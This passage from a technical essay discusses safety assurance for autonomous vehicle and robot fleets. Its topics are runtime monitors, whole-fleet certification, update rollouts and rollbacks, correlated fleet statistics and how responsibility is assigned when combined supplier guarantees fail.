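Coordination largely answers the objection, but it adds another shared dependency. On average across seven kinds of driving software, about 16% of the roadside computer's interventions were unnecessary, and about 6% of the safety violations happened without a preceding intervention. A car that receives no instruction follows its original plan, so a lost message can put it back on the dangerous path. The car should therefore keep its own emergency braking. The result suggests that in a warehouse, each vehicle should keep its own collision protection and the fleet manager should resolve deadlocks.

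Some requirements apply to the group rather than to any one robot. Each robot's monitor may confirm that the robot has left enough space around itself, even though the robots together have blocked an exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) notes that assurance methods for single machines do not explicitly address such shared requirements when messages can be lost or falsified. Its own method monitors the requirements of the whole group, but has been tried only in simulation.

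Another objection is that a monitor able to recognize a person may be as hard to verify as the main software, while one simple enough to verify may not recognize a person. *Certified Control* (2021) doubts that a conventional monitor can meet all the demands on it in an autonomous car. It proposes that the main software present evidence that its plan is safe, and that a simple monitor check only that evidence. The researchers tried this with lidar on a small race car.

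An attacker who can reach the main software may also reach a monitor on the same computer. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* therefore places the final safeguard outside the digital system. A safety scanner wired directly to the brakes offers similar protection, as long as nobody can change its settings over the network.

### Certifying a fixed fleet as one system

The integrator can avoid unknown partners by fixing the configuration of the whole installation. The safety case then covers only these 100 vehicles, 40 cameras, software versions and maps. The fixed pairs of tractors and implements are the closest commercial precedent among the examples here, although two machines are far easier to analyse than 100 vehicles.

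The main advantage is that the integrator knows every guarantee and can test all the vehicles together, including for deadlocks that no single vehicle shows. *AERoS* (2023) covers how to assure such emergent behaviour in robot swarms. The tests also have to compare what the robots do with what the plan requires. In an example in *IDDMBSE* (2026), engineers divided the requirements for a group of three robots into one mission per robot. The recorded paths showed that two robots met their requirements and the third narrowly missed its own.

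The drawback is that the integrator must revisit the safety case after every change. Suppose the warehouse has six kinds of components, each updated four times a year, and each update requires three weeks of tests. Testing all 24 updates separately would take 72 weeks. If the integrator combines them into four releases, testing takes 12 weeks, but an urgent security fix may then have to wait three months.

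This delay is the strongest objection, because an unpatched server can endanger the whole fleet. The integrator can reduce the delay by using contracts inside the fixed system. A security fix that leaves the camera's data age, error and detection rate unchanged then needs only a short test of those guarantees. If a fix changes any of them, the integrator has to reassess the claims that depend on it. Somebody still has to take measurements to confirm that the guarantees hold, because relying on the supplier's word would bring back the original problem.

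The surroundings of a fixed fleet can also change. A warehouse operator can keep other vehicles out, but a robotaxi company cannot decide which software other companies' cars run. Whole-fleet certification therefore suits warehouses, mines and drone shows much better than public roads.

### Keeping shared data out of safety functions

The simplest safety case applies the rule that remote data may only make the robot more cautious, so it needs no guarantees from the camera supplier. However, this rule slows the robot. In the three-level example, the robot would always take the bend at 0.9 metres per second instead of 2.0, losing about three seconds over five metres.

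The main objection is that a car on a fast road would have to slow down at every parked lorry that might hide a pedestrian, which human drivers often don't do. The approach is practical for slow robots, but it could make robotaxis too slow for their passengers and the traffic behind them.

If the remote camera works well for a year, the operator may raise the speed limit because there have been no accidents, without realizing that the camera prevented them. The integrator can test for this by switching off the remote data and repeating the test scenes at the current speed. If a robot then hits a dummy, the camera has become part of a safety function.

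For the warehouse, a sensible combination is to certify the installation as one system and keep shared data out of the safety functions wherever the lost time is acceptable. Conditional certificates are then needed only at the few corners where higher speed is worth the work. This is an engineering judgement, because none of the studies compares all four approaches on the same fleet.

### Keeping the case valid after an update

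A safety case describes the fleet as it was when the case was finished. According to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), people still maintain safety cases largely by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes. The integrator can make maintenance easier by linking each claim to the guarantees and software versions it depends on. When a camera supplier announces an update, the integrator can then search for the claims that need checking.

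Software can also evaluate parts of the case while the fleet is working. *ACCESS* (2024) recommends that this software only report whether the case still holds, and not control the robots. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes continuous assurance cases, in which experience from operation can strengthen, cast doubt on or refute a claim. Researchers have not yet worked out clear rules for how much this experience should count.

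An operator should install an update on a few vehicles first, to find frequent faults and limit the damage from rare ones. Suppose an update introduces a fault that appears on average once in 1,000 vehicle-hours. Five vehicles working around the clock for a week have a 57% chance of showing it, and 20 vehicles have a 97% chance. If the fault appears only once in 100,000 vehicle-hours, even the 20 vehicles have about a 3% chance of showing it.

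Updating vehicles in small groups can also hide problems that depend on how many have been updated. In a fleet of 100, if new software doubles the messages each vehicle sends, updating five vehicles raises the network load by 5%, which may go unnoticed, but updating all 100 doubles it. The integrator should therefore test the full load before the rollout begins, and test old and new versions together, because the fleet will contain both during the change.

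Permitted uses can also grow in stages. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that authorities repeatedly revise where and how a system may operate, instead of using one fixed set of tests. This could help where tests before deployment are not enough. For the mining project ASUMI, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists laboratory tests, simulation and an analysis of dependent failures, but says stronger evidence from harsh underground conditions is still needed. Running a few machines in a closed section of the mine could provide some of that evidence.

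During each stage, the operator should monitor the assumptions in the safety case as well as the accidents.

| What to monitor | Warning sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Messages older than 0.2 s, counted for each corner | Share rises at one corner | Lower the speed there |
| Difference between camera and scanner positions | Always in the same direction | Recalibrate the camera |
| Deceleration at ordinary stops | Several vehicles brake badly in one place | Inspect the floor |
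| Vehicles stopped at the same time | More than independent faults would explain | Pause the update and look for a shared cause |
| People whom the scanner detected but the camera had missed | Any case inside the camera's area | Return to the speed that is safe without the camera |

Fleet averages can hide a local problem. If 20 corners carry equal traffic, and 10% of messages arrive late at one corner but none do at the others, only 0.5% of messages across the fleet are late.

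If a warning sign appears, the operator may have to roll back to the previous version. It should decide in advance which values trigger a rollback, because staff may otherwise wait for an accident. It also has to test the rollback. Old vehicle software may be unable to process messages from an updated camera, and a vehicle that was switched off during the rollback may return with the faulty version. A vehicle should therefore check the camera's version when connecting to it, and drive slowly if that version is not in the vehicle's safety case. If the update closed a security hole, rolling back reopens it, so the operator may have to stop or isolate the vehicles instead.

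These measures work only if the companies tell each other what they find. The camera supplier should announce changes before releasing them, and the operator should report near misses to the integrator and suppliers. After the San Francisco blackout, Smith argued that Waymo should be much more open about its incidents. He wants the company to explain what happened, what it does not yet know and how it will reduce the risk of similar incidents, and later to report when and how it took those steps. Other operators with the same dependency need that later report to know whether a repair was made.

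### Why a thousand vehicle-days are not a thousand tests

Operators often support a safety case with the distance or time their fleet has driven without an accident. If 100 vehicles work for ten days, they accumulate 1,000 vehicle-days. But on any one day, all the vehicles operate with the same weather, network and number of people in the building, so their results are not independent.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation between 0 and 1. At 0, the vehicles' results on the same day have nothing to do with each other, and at 1 they are always the same. For groups of equal size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information is

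total observations / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 168. At 0.2, it falls to about 48. A small correlation has a large effect because each vehicle shares its day with 99 others.

The difference matters when the operator claims that failures are rare. If 1,000 independent vehicle-days pass without a failure, the true rate is probably below 0.3% per vehicle-day, at 95% confidence. With only 168 independent vehicle-days, the limit is about 1.8%, six times higher. The second limit is approximate, but using the first would be misleading. Damera and colleagues also make independence a condition of the 9.5% limit they derive from 30 successful runs.

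Running more vehicles on the same days adds little information. Doubling the fleet to 200 vehicles over the same ten days raises the number of independent observations from 168 to only 183, and no fleet size could raise it above 200. Running the original 100 vehicles for 20 days instead doubles the number to 336. A large fleet therefore cannot replace a long trial that includes different seasons, staff and loads.

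Even the 168 may be too high, because the calculation assumes that the ten days are independent. If all the vehicles use the same map and software throughout, one unnoticed fault affects every day. The Phoenix recall involved a mistake that every car with the same software could make. Correlation between days is hard to measure when failures are rare. An operator can estimate it from more frequent events, such as late messages or needless stops, but only roughly, because serious failures may have different causes.

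### When every guarantee held and the fleet still failed

Suppose the robot at the bend hits someone. The investigators find that the message was 0.2 seconds old, the position was wrong by 0.3 metres and the robot braked at 1.5 metres per second squared. Every supplier kept its guarantee, but nobody had accounted for the person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The person covered about 2.5 metres in the 1.5 seconds from the measurement until the robot stopped, so the robot would have needed 4.5 metres instead of 2.0.

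The mistake lies in how the guarantees were combined, so the integrator should answer for it. Schneider, Reich and colleagues similarly conclude that when machines cooperate temporarily, one system has to organize the cooperation and take responsibility for the whole. In the farm example, that system is the application that controls the tractor, so responsibility falls on its manufacturer. In a warehouse where the operator bought the vehicles, cameras and fleet manager separately, the operator may have taken on the integrator's role without realizing it.

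In Damera and colleagues' simulation, a component is responsible for a broken guarantee only if its assumption had held until then. If the robot's controller turned too fast and the positioning software then gave a wrong position, the controller is at fault. If several guarantees failed, the first one to fail before a dangerous approach generally determines which component is responsible. If the surroundings and all the other components behaved as specified, the controller is responsible, because its requirement was calculated to be sufficient in that case.

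The rule gives a fair answer only if the requirement was complete. The unsafe design in the experiment met the simpler requirement it was given, so blaming its designer would overlook the person who left out the tolerances. Investigators should therefore ask who wrote a requirement, who failed to meet it and who was supposed to check it. If a camera update makes messages 0.5 seconds old, the supplier has broken its guarantee, but a robot that drives on at full speed also lacks a check that its maker should have built in.

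This assigns engineering responsibility, but a court may decide differently because legal liability depends on national law and the companies' contracts with each other. Several companies may be liable for the same injury. They should therefore agree before the fleet starts work on who combines the guarantees, who must announce changes and who can stop the fleet. They also need shared records in which each robot stores the age, stated error and software version of every message that influenced its speed, so that investigators can work out which guarantee failed first. Without those records, each supplier can show that its own product works, but nobody can reconstruct why the robot did not stop.
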